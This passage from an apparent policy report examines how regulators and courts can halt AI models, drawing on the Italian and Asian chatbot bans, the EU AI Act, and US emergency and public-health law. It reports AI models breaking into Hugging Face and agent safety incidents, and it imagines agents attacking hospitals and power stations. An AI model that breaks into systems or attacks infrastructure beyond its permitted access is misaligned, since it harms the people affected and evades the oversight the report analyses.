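Italy would therefore find it harder, though not impossible, to ban ChatGPT today. The GDPR still lets a national regulator act alone in exceptional circumstances for up to three months, much longer than the 2023 ban lasted. Ireland's regulator has also shown that it can move quickly. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X, Elon Musk's social network, from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the next month. The case halted only that use of data, and Grok stayed online throughout.

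### DeepSeek, the ban that didn't keep users out

The Garante was even faster with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. It sent the company questions on January 28, 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to it and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. On January 30 the authority ordered it to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the violations the authority found, including that DeepSeek stored users' data in China without the required safeguards and had no representative in the EU.

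The order recorded that the chatbot's website still worked in Italy and that existing users could still log in. To cut them off, the Garante needed the cooperation of DeepSeek or internet providers. It wrote to an association of providers but had no legal power to make them block the site, Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. Italian law did let authorities order such blocks against illegal betting and pirated football. The providers said they were willing to talk but did not block the site.

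DeepSeek still answered when officials at Italy's competition authority typed "Ciao, come stai?" into it on December 10, 2025, more than ten months after another Italian regulator had banned it. The officials were investigating whether the company warned consumers well enough about false answers. Six days later, the authority accepted DeepSeek's promise to add warnings in Italian and translate its terms of use, which would be the first time the company had adapted its site for any country (AGCM (2025)). DeepSeek had added the warnings by the end of April 2026, according to the authority's press release (AGCM (2026)).

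Italy's ban removed the DeepSeek app from stores, which probably put off many casual users, but anyone with a browser could keep using the service. The competition authority's evidence contradicts the Cross-Border Data Forum's article, which describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

Italy's competition authority can suspend a company's business for up to 30 days if the company repeatedly breaks its commitments, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). But the authority might have the same trouble as the Garante in enforcing a suspension against a company with no office outside China.

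DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights. Someone who runs a copy on a computer in Milan sends no data to China, which largely removes the privacy complaint and the regulator's reason to intervene. But running a copy locally would not reduce any danger from the model itself.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

At the start of 2026, people were using Grok's image tool to make sexual pictures of women and children from ordinary photographs. Indonesia became the first country to block the chatbot on January 10, Reuters reported (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia blocked it a day later, followed by the Philippines.

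Malaysia's communications regulator sent formal notices to X and to xAI, the company that makes Grok, on January 3 and 8. It demanded effective safeguards against images that could break Malaysian law, citing Section 233, which covers obscene and offensive content online (TechNode Global, 2026). When the misuse continued, it restricted access to Grok. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that officials met X's representatives on January 21 and lifted the restriction two days later, after X confirmed that the safeguards were working.

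Indonesia took longer to restore access to Grok and kept more control over it. X is registered there as an online service provider and has to follow the country's rules. It sent the communications minister a letter promising technical safeguards, limits on some features and a procedure for handling incidents. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports that the ministry began restoring access on those terms, would keep checking X's compliance and threatened to block Grok again if it found violations. AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) dates the announcement to February 1.

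Unlike the Garante, these governments could restrict access without the company's agreement. But users can easily get around a national block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Grok is also built into X, so a government that wants to keep X running needs the company's help to switch off the chatbot completely. The blocks worked mainly by putting pressure on X, which changed the product to get its users back.

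### A danger outside the regulator's field

None of these regulators had to show that an AI model was dangerous in general. If a hosted model could teach untrained people to make a deadly virus, or its agents started shutting down electricity substations, California's DMV could act only if the model was driving cars. In some countries, a communications regulator might treat the virus instructions as illegal content, but an attack on a substation isn't content.

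Privacy regulators have some authority over nearly every hosted chatbot, because almost all of them handle personal data. If an agent were stealing patients' records, a privacy regulator would have clear grounds to act. In other emergencies, it could probably find some privacy violation, especially in a new product. The Cross-Border Data Forum's article is skeptical about the size of OpenAI's fine but describes the violations in ChatGPT's first months as hard to contest.

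A privacy order would keep a dangerous model offline only until the company fixed the privacy fault. OpenAI got ChatGPT back online by adding notices, data controls and an age check. A developer could do the same for a model that helps people make viruses, and the privacy regulator would then have no good reason to keep it offline. A court might also throw out an order if the record showed that officials had used privacy law to deal with a different problem.

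A national block does less to prevent virus design or attacks by AI agents than it does to prevent harm from fake images. Blocking Grok in Indonesia mostly protects people from what others nearby might do with it. Someone in another country could still use a blocked model to design a virus, and the model's agents, running on servers in Virginia, could still reach an Indonesian power station. To stop those agents, Indonesia would need help from the company or the American government.

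### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, avoids much of this problem by letting the European Commission act against systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including risks to public health and security. This power would cover a model that helped people make viruses, regardless of the model's privacy policy.

The Commission's AI Office handles these cases. It can ask a provider for documents and evaluate the model if they are not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientists. *Article 92*, on the European Commission's website, requires the Office to consult a board of member states' representatives before either kind of evaluation. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

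The Commission may then ask the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may talk to the provider first, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. *Article 93* requires an evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore request a recall without an evaluation, though it would then have little evidence to show a court.

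Under the Act, these measures are requests, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 has no deadlines and no separate procedure for emergencies. A company could withdraw a model within hours of a request, as Anthropic did in June, or keep it running and contest the fine.

Providers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI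 and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). There is no sign that it has asked any provider to withdraw a model.

The EU may struggle to investigate a crisis quickly. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its AI Act powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030. Access to information is another weakness. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

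National regulators deal with most finished products built on AI models. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, they can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within at most 15 working days, and can restrict the system if the company doesn't comply. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for this work was.

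The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into products that other laws already regulate, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay doesn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, from December 2, 2026. The ban is aimed at products like Grok, whose images led the Commission to investigate X in January under a separate law on digital services.

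Withdrawal and recall only take a model away from customers. If a developer hasn't released a model, there is nothing to withdraw, even though the developer may be running it on its own servers with internet access.

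## Public-health orders: broad powers that courts narrowed

A privacy or transport regulator can halt an AI service only for reasons within its own field, but public-health laws are worded much more broadly. Federal law lets health officials take any "other measures" they judge necessary against disease, and many governors have general powers to protect life and property in an emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used these powers to close businesses, forbid evictions and keep people at home.

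Courts blocked several of the broadest orders, mostly because the statutes didn't authorize them. Judges seldom disputed that the virus was dangerous. An order to shut down an AI model would have even less support in a disease-control law, but a governor's general emergency power might authorize a brief shutdown.

### Federal and state health powers

The main federal power is 42 U.S.C. 264, *Regulations to control communicable diseases*, which allows the surgeon general to make and enforce regulations that "in his judgment are necessary" to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or crossing state lines. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now exercises this power. The statute lists inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals or articles, and then adds "other measures". Officials can detain people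 only for diseases that the president has put on a list.

The health secretary can also declare a public health emergency, but that mainly releases money and relaxes rules. It doesn't give him a general power to close businesses.

States have a general authority, called the police power, to protect their residents' health and safety, whereas the federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it. But a governor or health department usually needs a state law granting it some of that authority.

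### What *Jacobson* decided

In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's board of health ordered residents to get vaccinated unless they had been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years. Henning Jacobson refused, saying that a childhood vaccination had made him suffer for a long time and that his son had also reacted badly to vaccination. A court fined him five dollars.

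The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Jacobson by seven votes to two in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community may defend itself against an epidemic, and that the legislature, not a jury, should choose between competing medical theories. Under the ruling, a court should step in only if a health law has no "real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly violates constitutional rights.

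Government lawyers often cited *Jacobson* in 2020, sometimes for more than it decided. A Massachusetts statute expressly let boards of health require vaccination, so the Court only had to decide whether the Constitution forbade it. The city fined people who refused but did not vaccinate them by force. Harlan also left room for an exception where vaccination would seriously harm somebody, and he warned that courts could stop "arbitrary and oppressive" measures. Jacobson himself made no claim about speech or religion. In November 2020, the Supreme Court voted five to four to block New York's caps of 10 and 25 people at worship services after religious groups challenged them on religious-freedom grounds.

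*Jacobson* would help a state defend a law that plainly allowed officials to shut down dangerous AI models, but it would do little for an official acting without such a law.

### The eviction ban

On September 4, 2020, the CDC banned many evictions for unpaid rent because people who lost their homes might crowd in with others and spread COVID-19. Congress extended the ban once, through January 2021, and the CDC then extended it three more times, through July.

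A federal judge in Washington found the CDC's eviction ban unlawful but paused her ruling during the appeal. On June 29, 2021, the Supreme Court left that pause in place by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the fifth vote, agreed with the landlords that the CDC had exceeded its authority. He voted to let the ban continue because it had only a few weeks left and the time would help states hand out rent aid. He said that any further extension would need a new law.

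Congress did not extend the eviction ban. On August 3 the CDC issued a new one anyway, citing the more contagious Delta variant and limiting the ban to counties with substantial or high transmission. The Supreme Court ended it on August 26 by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021).

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Blocks Enforcement of the CDC's Eviction Moratorium* (2021) explains the Court's reasoning that the measures listed in section 264 attack a disease directly, by "identifying, isolating, and destroying" it, while an eviction affects the disease's spread only indirectly. The Court called the statute "a wafer-thin reed" for so large a power. It said that the landlords were virtually certain to win, though it did not formally decide the case, which was still on appeal.

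Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, answered that the CDC's authority was at least debatable, that lower courts had split on it, and that the risk to other people's lives was more serious than the landlords' potential loss of rent. The words "other measures" support him, but the majority had good reason to read them narrowly, because almost anything people do can affect how a disease spreads. The majority asked whether the CDC could also make manufacturers give away computers so that people could work from home.

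### Two vaccine mandates, two results

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can issue an emergency temporary standard without waiting for public comment. To do so, it must find that workers face "grave danger" from harmful substances or agents or from "new hazards", and that the standard is necessary to protect them.

On November 5, 2021, OSHA issued a standard telling employers with at least 100 workers to require that each worker either be vaccinated or test weekly and wear a mask. A federal appeals court suspended the standard the next day. A second appeals court, which had taken over all the challenges, revived it on December 17. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court voted six to three to suspend it again in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*.

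OSHA had estimated that the rule would affect about 84 million workers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022), the majority held that the agency may regulate dangers of work but not dangers of daily life that people also happen to face at work. It could still protect researchers who handled the virus, or people in especially cramped workplaces. Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine. The dissenters pointed out that the statute never limits OSHA to hazards that exist only at work. (Fire, for example, is dangerous at home too.)

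On the same day, the Court upheld a different mandate by five votes to four in *Biden v. Missouri* (Somin 2022, *A Major Question of Power*). The health secretary had required vaccination for staff at hospitals and other institutions that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health insurance programs. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh voted against the OSHA rule but for this one.

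The Court let the hospital rule stand, even though it covered roughly 10 million workers, because the secretary's power closely matched the problem. Congress had told him to set conditions for the health and safety of patients, he had long required hospitals to control infections, and unvaccinated staff could infect patients. The Court also accepted that the danger was urgent enough for him to skip public comment.

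This rule suggests a narrow way for federal health officials to act against an AI system. If a model that hospitals used to set drug doses began making lethal mistakes, the secretary could plausibly require hospitals that take Medicare funding to stop using it, but could not use the same power to make the developer withdraw it from other users.

### Wisconsin: the wrong official and the wrong procedure

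Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, declared a health emergency on March 12, 2020. On April 16, Andrea Palm, who ran the state's health department, issued a stay-at-home order due to last until May 26. The order closed businesses she considered nonessential, and violators faced up to 30 days in jail. She relied on her department's disease-control statute rather than the governor's emergency powers.

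The legislature challenged the order directly in the Wisconsin Supreme Court on April 21. In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* (2020), decided on May 13, the court voted four to three to strike down all of the order except, in substance, the school closures. The majority considered the order a "rule" because it applied to everyone in the state, and Palm could issue a rule only through the rulemaking process. The majority also held that she had exceeded her powers under the statute. For instance, the statute let her department quarantine people who were infected or suspected of being infected, but she had confined everyone.

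Palm could have issued an emergency rule, which can take effect in about two weeks, whereas an ordinary rule often takes more than a year (Henning and Grosz, 2020, *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*). Two weeks is reasonably fast for a pandemic that lasts for months, but too slow to stop an AI agent that is already attacking hospitals.

The majority recognized this difference, writing that a governor can respond at once to a forest fire because there is no time for debate, but cannot rely on emergency powers indefinitely during a pandemic. An order to one named developer would also be less vulnerable than Palm's, because Wisconsin's definition of a rule excludes orders directed at specifically named persons. The disease statute would still have to authorize the order, which was the other problem with Palm's.

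One dissenter, Justice Brian Hagedorn, thought Palm's order wasn't a rule because it would have no effect after the outbreak. His reading fits emergency orders better, though it would have let a department govern the whole state without the legislative oversight of rulemaking. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2020) noted that no other state's stay-at-home order had ended because of a court decision.

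### Michigan: an emergency without an end

Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, could act under two emergency laws. A 1976 law ends an emergency after 28 days unless the legislature extends it. A 1945 law had no time limit and let her issue orders "to protect life and property" until she declared the emergency over.

Whitmer declared an emergency on March 10, 2020. She later asked legislators for a 70-day extension, but they extended it only through April 30. That day, she ended the emergency under the 1976 law and immediately declared it again, while also continuing it under the 1945 law.

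On October 2, 2020, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the governor on both laws in *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court*. All seven justices agreed that she couldn't avoid the 28-day limit by declaring the same emergency twice. A four-to-three majority struck down the 1945 law because it gave the governor legislative power. Justice Stephen Markman reasoned that the broader and longer-lasting a power is, the more precise its standards must be. The 1945 law covered almost any subject for an unlimited time, and it required only that her orders be "reasonable" and necessary.

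Chief Justice Bridget McCormack replied that those standards were as precise as the subject allowed. She had a point, because a legislature writing a general emergency law can't know what the next emergency will be. A law precise enough to satisfy Markman might have left out AI. His reasoning binds only Michigan, though, and federal courts have rarely struck down a law for delegating too much power.

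The state still had restrictions after losing both laws. By October 6, its health department and some local governments had issued their own orders (Page-Gourley, 2020, *MDHHS and Municipal Emergency Orders Issued Following Michigan Supreme Court Ruling*). A week later, *Michigan Supreme Court* (Page-Gourley, 2020) reported that Whitmer's orders had "no continuing legal effect". An AI company that defeated one shutdown order might likewise receive another from a different official under a different statute.

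### How legislatures cut these powers

Many state legislatures then rewrote their emergency laws. By September 2021 at least 26 states had permanently weakened public-health powers, according to a count by Kaiser Health News. The new limits took several forms:

- Kentucky's legislature overrode its governor's veto in February 2021 to end many emergency restrictions, including those on businesses, after 30 days unless legislators extend them. The state's supreme court allowed the limits to take effect that August.
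- Ohio's legislature also overrode a veto. A governor's emergency there now ends after 90 days without an extension, and legislators can end it themselves after 30.
- Pennsylvania's voters changed the state constitution in May 2021. A disaster declaration had lasted up to 90 days, and it now lasts 21 unless the legislature extends it.
- Michigan's legislature repealed the 1945 law in July 2021 after a petition campaign, so Whitmer could not veto the repeal.

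One such attempt failed in Indiana, where the state's supreme court in 2022 struck down a law that let legislators call a special session during an emergency. The court held that the state constitution gives that power only to the governor.

Legislators were reacting to Covid, but several of these limits apply to emergencies in general, so they would cover an AI emergency too. They would do little to stop a governor from initially switching off a model. Even Pennsylvania's 21-day limit is longer than the 18 days that Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline in June 2026. The limits would matter if officials still didn't know how to make the model safe when the time ran out, because the shutdown could then continue only if legislators voted to extend it.

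### Why a disease law doesn't cover software

Section 264 covers communicable diseases, which the CDC's regulations define as illnesses caused by infectious agents or their toxic products. That definition excludes computer viruses and AI agents that copy themselves between servers. Officials also couldn't use the section to destroy a model's weights, which aren't an "infected or contaminated" article. State disease-control laws such as Wisconsin's have the same limit.

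Deaths alone would not change this. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's ventilators, patients would die, but not from a communicable disease. The CDC could help investigate and advise hospitals, but it would have no more authority to control the agent than to recall a car with faulty brakes.

Another federal health law does reach some software. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats patients. If a device will probably cause serious harm or death, the agency can order the company to stop distributing it immediately, and then offers the company a hearing within 10 days. This emergency power can apply to AI, but like the aviation regulator's, it covers a product only for certain uses. A general chatbot doesn't normally become a medical device because a user asks it about a symptom.

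### An outbreak that began with an AI model

The CDC's case would be much stronger if a person had used a model to make a dangerous virus. Suppose a new strain of flu appears in Chicago, and investigators find that the man who released it got help making it from a hosted model. The agency could isolate patients, quarantine travellers and destroy his samples and contaminated equipment. It might also want the developer to take the model offline before someone else used it to make another strain.

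A court following *Alabama Association of Realtors* would probably refuse to let the CDC shut down a whole model because it gives instructions for making viruses, particularly if most people used it for unrelated work. The Supreme Court described section 264 as a power to deal with the disease itself, and a model can't infect anyone. Another person would have to follow its instructions, obtain materials and release the result. The government would fairly argue that the statute covers the "introduction" of disease as well as its spread, and that such a model is closer to the source of disease than an eviction is. The order would also apply to one company, whereas the eviction ban covered millions of homes.

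A demand for the developer's records would be more likely to succeed. The man's conversations might show which genetic changes he made and whether he planned a second release, which would help officials identify the disease and find people at risk. The CDC might also ask the developer to block one set of virus instructions, though even that would require a strained reading of the statute. Switching off the model would not help the people already infected.

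### An emergency standard for AI at work

OSHA's power does not depend on disease, and "new hazards" could easily include an AI system. If a model controlling warehouse robots began driving them into workers, OSHA could require employers to disconnect it or keep people away from the machines. The danger would come from the job, as the Supreme Court requires. The risk from a chatbot that gave office workers harmful medical advice would be more like the risk from Covid, because they could get the same advice at home.

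Even for the robots, an OSHA emergency standard might be slow. Joe Biden announced the vaccination rule on September 9, 2021, and OSHA took eight weeks to publish it. The appeals court that first suspended the rule counted ten emergency standards in the agency's 50 years. Opponents had challenged six of them in court, and only one of those had survived. OSHA is also supposed to replace an emergency standard with a permanent one within six months.

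When a particular workplace poses an imminent danger, OSHA can ask a federal judge for an order, which may be quicker. An inspector can't close the site on his own authority. OSHA regulates employers, so it could stop a warehouse from using the model but generally could not make the developer stop offering it to the public.

### A governor's general powers: California

Some state emergency laws aren't tied to disease or work. California's is the most important for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco.

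Under the California Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when there is a disaster or "extreme peril" to people or property that local governments can't handle alone. The Act lists fires, floods, epidemics and cyberterrorism as examples, and also covers "other conditions". An AI agent disabling water systems across the state would almost certainly qualify, even if it wasn't terrorism because nobody had intended it.

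The governor may then exercise all of the state's police power within the area he designates. He can suspend many state regulations and take private property if the state pays for it. The Act forbids him to commandeer newspapers or broadcasters but doesn't mention AI companies or data centers. Disobeying an order is a misdemeanor punishable by up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000. A large company would worry less about that penalty than about a court order enforcing the governor's order.

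Like the Michigan law, California's Emergency Services Act has no fixed time limit. The state's Covid emergency lasted from March 4, 2020, to February 28, 2023. But a state appeals court upheld the Act in *Newsom v. Superior Court* (2021), after two legislators challenged an order about the 2020 election. The court held that the governor could make new rules during an emergency and that the Act had enough safeguards. The governor must end the emergency as soon as conditions allow, and the legislature can end it by a resolution that the governor can't veto.

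On that reading, Governor Gavin Newsom could probably order a California developer to stop serving a model for a few days while it was attacking hospitals or water systems in the state. His order would be easier to defend if it named the model, explained the link to the attacks and set a date for review. But the statute doesn't mention shutting down software, and no court has decided whether it covers that. California is also considering a shutdown power specifically for AI.

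Geography would be a bigger obstacle than the definition of an emergency. *Jacobson* described the police power as covering matters within a state that don't necessarily affect people elsewhere. If Newsom ordered Anthropic's staff in San Francisco to switch off a model, customers in Texas and Canada would lose it too, and the company could argue that California was regulating the whole country's commerce. He could order it to block only Californians, but agents running elsewhere could still attack systems in the state, a weakness shared by Indonesia's block on Grok. Anthropic's San Francisco staff could stop those agents if the company still controlled them. Otherwise Newsom would need help from other states or the federal government.

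## How quickly courts stop emergency orders, and on what grounds

If a governor or the Commerce Department ordered an AI model offline, the developer could sue the same day, but whether that helped would depend as much on how quickly a court ruled as on the law. The table counts days from the date officials issued each order. A "first ruling" is the first decision on whether the order was probably lawful. It excludes decisions that refused emergency relief without addressing that question, such as one made the day after Truman seized the steel mills.

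| Order | Date issued | Days to first ruling | Days to final ruling or withdrawal | Did the target comply meanwhile? | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | April 8, 1952 | 22 | 55 | Yes, under protest | Steel companies |
| Ban on foreign DC-10s | June 6, 1979 | About 2 years | 37 (withdrawn) | Yes | Foreign airlines, after the ban had ended |
| TikTok ban | September 18, 2020 | 9 | 264 (withdrawn) | The ban never took effect | TikTok, provisionally |
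| Second eviction ban | August 3, 2021 | 10 | 23 | Mostly | Landlords |
| Workplace vaccine rule | November 5, 2021 | 1 | 69 | Little was due yet | Employers and states |
| Worldwide tariffs | April 2, 2025 | 56 | 324 | Yes, importers paid | Importers |
| Anthropic export order | June 12, 2026 | No ruling | 18 (withdrawn) | Yes, within hours | Nobody |

### Courts usually arrive late

Of these orders, challengers stopped only the TikTok ban and the vaccine rule before they had much effect. Officials had announced both in advance, which gave app stores nine days before they had to drop TikTok and gave employers weeks before they had to comply. The steel seizure and the Anthropic order took effect within hours, so the companies had to obey before they could contest them. An order to stop a dangerous AI model would almost certainly work the same way.

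A company can also win in the first court and get no immediate relief, because a higher court can put the ruling on hold. The trade court ruled against the tariffs on May 28, 2025, and an appeals court put that ruling on hold the next day. The same thing happened to the steel companies in 1952. The first eviction ban, which the table omits, lasted almost eleven months, including nearly three after a judge had found it unlawful. The Supreme Court blocked its replacement after 23 days, largely because the justices had already considered the legal question. The first company to challenge a new kind of AI order should expect a timetable closer to that of the first eviction ban.

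An unlawful order can hold up a technology for even longer. In January 2025 Donald Trump halted federal approvals for offshore wind leasing. A Massachusetts judge cancelled the halt that December as arbitrary and contrary to law, and the government dropped its appeal in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Drops Its Appeal in Wind-Lease Pause Suit* (2026).

Courts also sometimes wrongly block emergency measures. In late November 2021, judges blocked the vaccination rule for hospital staff, and it stayed blocked in about half the states for roughly six weeks until the Supreme Court let it take effect. Hospitals could still apply the rule after that delay. But if an AI agent were attacking power stations and a judge suspended the shutdown order on the first day, the agent could do the damage the order was meant to prevent before the government won its appeal a month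 later.

The government's record across all emergency orders is surely much better than its record in the last column of this table. These cases are famous because somebody challenged the orders, often up to the Supreme Court, and people tend to challenge the orders that look weakest. Airlines obey most emergency airworthiness directives without suing, and chip companies have obeyed is-informed letters for years.

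### The major questions doctrine

Most shutdown cases would start with the argument that the statute doesn't authorize the order. The major questions doctrine makes that argument easier to win. The doctrine's roots include a 2000 decision that the Food and Drug Administration couldn't regulate tobacco under its general power over drugs. A Supreme Court majority first used the doctrine's name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

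Under the doctrine, a court first asks whether the "history and breadth" of the power officials claim, or its economic and political significance, gives reason to hesitate before concluding that Congress granted it. If so, general statutory wording isn't enough, and officials must show clear authorization. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are more likely to hesitate when an agency finds a sweeping new power in an old statute.

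A court would have found the first step difficult, which is deciding whether the June order raised a major question. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented, but it concerned two models from one company, while the tariffs covered imports from almost every trading partner. A brief order against a named model might not raise a major question, while an open-ended ban on every advanced model almost certainly would.

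The novelty of using an old statute in a new way should also count less against an AI order than it did against the tariffs. Earlier presidents could have used IEEPA to impose tariffs, and Chief Justice Roberts found it telling that none had. Nobody could have applied a 1950 or 1977 statute to chatbots before chatbots existed, so the lack of precedent is weak evidence of what Congress meant.

The tariff case did not settle whether the doctrine applies in emergencies and foreign affairs. Roberts and two colleagues refused to make an exception for either, though Arnold & Porter points out that they left open a possible exception for wartime. The three justices also applied the doctrine to the president, so in their view he can't avoid it by signing an order himself. The three dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs.

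The three justices who used the doctrine disagree about what it is. Justice Gorsuch sees it as a safeguard for the separation of powers, while Justice Barrett sees it as the ordinary reading of a law in context. Her view may favor the government more, because a sensible reader expects an emergency law to cover some emergencies that its drafters didn't foresee. If an AI case reached the Court, the government's chances might therefore depend on Barrett.

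### Is an AI model speech?

A developer would also argue that an order to switch off its model violates the First Amendment. The closest precedents concern software, and two of them arose from export controls.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court ruled 2–1 that source code is expression and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the decision is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

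*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to the government. The judges accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. They reasoned that the government may restrict what a program does if it isn't trying to suppress what the program expresses. An order restricting a model because it breaks into hospital networks fits that reasoning well.

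The *Bernstein* judges stressed that programmers read code and use it to exchange ideas. This reasoning is little help to a developer defending model weights, which people cannot read.

Whether a model's answers are protected speech is a closer question, and courts have barely begun to address it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Judge Anne Conway in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive it. Users' rights may turn out to be the better argument, because a court can accept them without deciding whether a machine can speak.

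Courts may not have to settle any of this, because they can assume that the First Amendment applies, as the Supreme Court did in January 2025 when it upheld the 2024 law forcing the sale of TikTok. The Court used an intermediate test, under which the government needed an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and the law could not burden substantially more speech than necessary. An order to stop an AI model from hacking would easily pass the first part. Whether it passed the second would depend on whether a filter, or a ban on particular customers, would have worked nearly as well as a shutdown. Officials acting on an old emergency statute might also get less deference than Congress did for a law written specifically about TikTok.

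### Punishing a critic

A company that has quarreled with the government can also argue that officials violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its own public statements. This claim doesn't depend on whether AI output is speech. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on this ground in August 2026, in the dispute over the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company.

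The company has to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing without that speech, not just that it could have. The Pentagon failed largely because of its own memorandum, which said that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

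Officials with a good reason to shut down a critic's model would therefore need a record of technical evidence, preferably evidence they would also act on against the critic's competitors. Even then, the result might depend on the court. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's other designation of Anthropic a month after Lin's ruling, despite the same history of public insults.

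### Acting first and holding a hearing later

The Constitution's guarantee of due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something important. Courts weigh what the company stands to lose, how likely the government's procedure is to produce a mistake and how far extra steps would reduce that risk, and how much those steps would burden the government.

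Urgency can justify acting before a hearing. For instance, warning a suspected terrorist group that its money will be frozen would let the group move it. Lin found no comparable urgency in Anthropic's case. The lack of a hearing mattered because Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company could disable Claude on military systems.

She relied partly on *Hesai* (2026), in which the appeals court in Washington considered the Pentagon's decision to label Hesai a Chinese military company. The court held that officials must notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply, unless they can show a particular need for haste. Hesai's victory was limited, because the judges sent the decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling the label.

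An AI agent attacking hospitals would be about as clear an emergency as a court ever sees, so due process would seldom prevent a shutdown on the first day. The developer's due-process claim would get stronger over time. If officials still hadn't shown the developer their evidence after three weeks, they would have trouble explaining why they couldn't. A foreign developer with no presence in the United States may have no due-process rights.

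### Paying for the shutdown

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. This requirement rarely stops an order, because a company that can sue for money afterwards generally can't get an injunction against the taking itself.

The government would probably owe a developer compensation if it took over the developer's chips to defend hospitals, but probably not if it only ordered the developer to stop. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would move to more useful work. The owners sued, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that they were owed nothing, because the government had not taken possession of the mines or used them. In 2002 the Court also held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe, far longer than the 18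 days without Fable 5, was not automatically a taking.

Landlords have done somewhat better. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), an appeals court allowed a claim for compensation over the first eviction ban to proceed. The government had argued that it owed nothing because the ban was unlawful. The court rejected that argument, but its reasoning depended on the landlords' right to exclude people from their buildings. That reasoning may not help an AI developer under a shutdown order, because the developer still controls who enters its data center.

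### Who can sue when the company gives in

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the order caused and that a judge could remedy. The developer could easily show this. In June, though, Anthropic preferred to negotiate, and only a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued.

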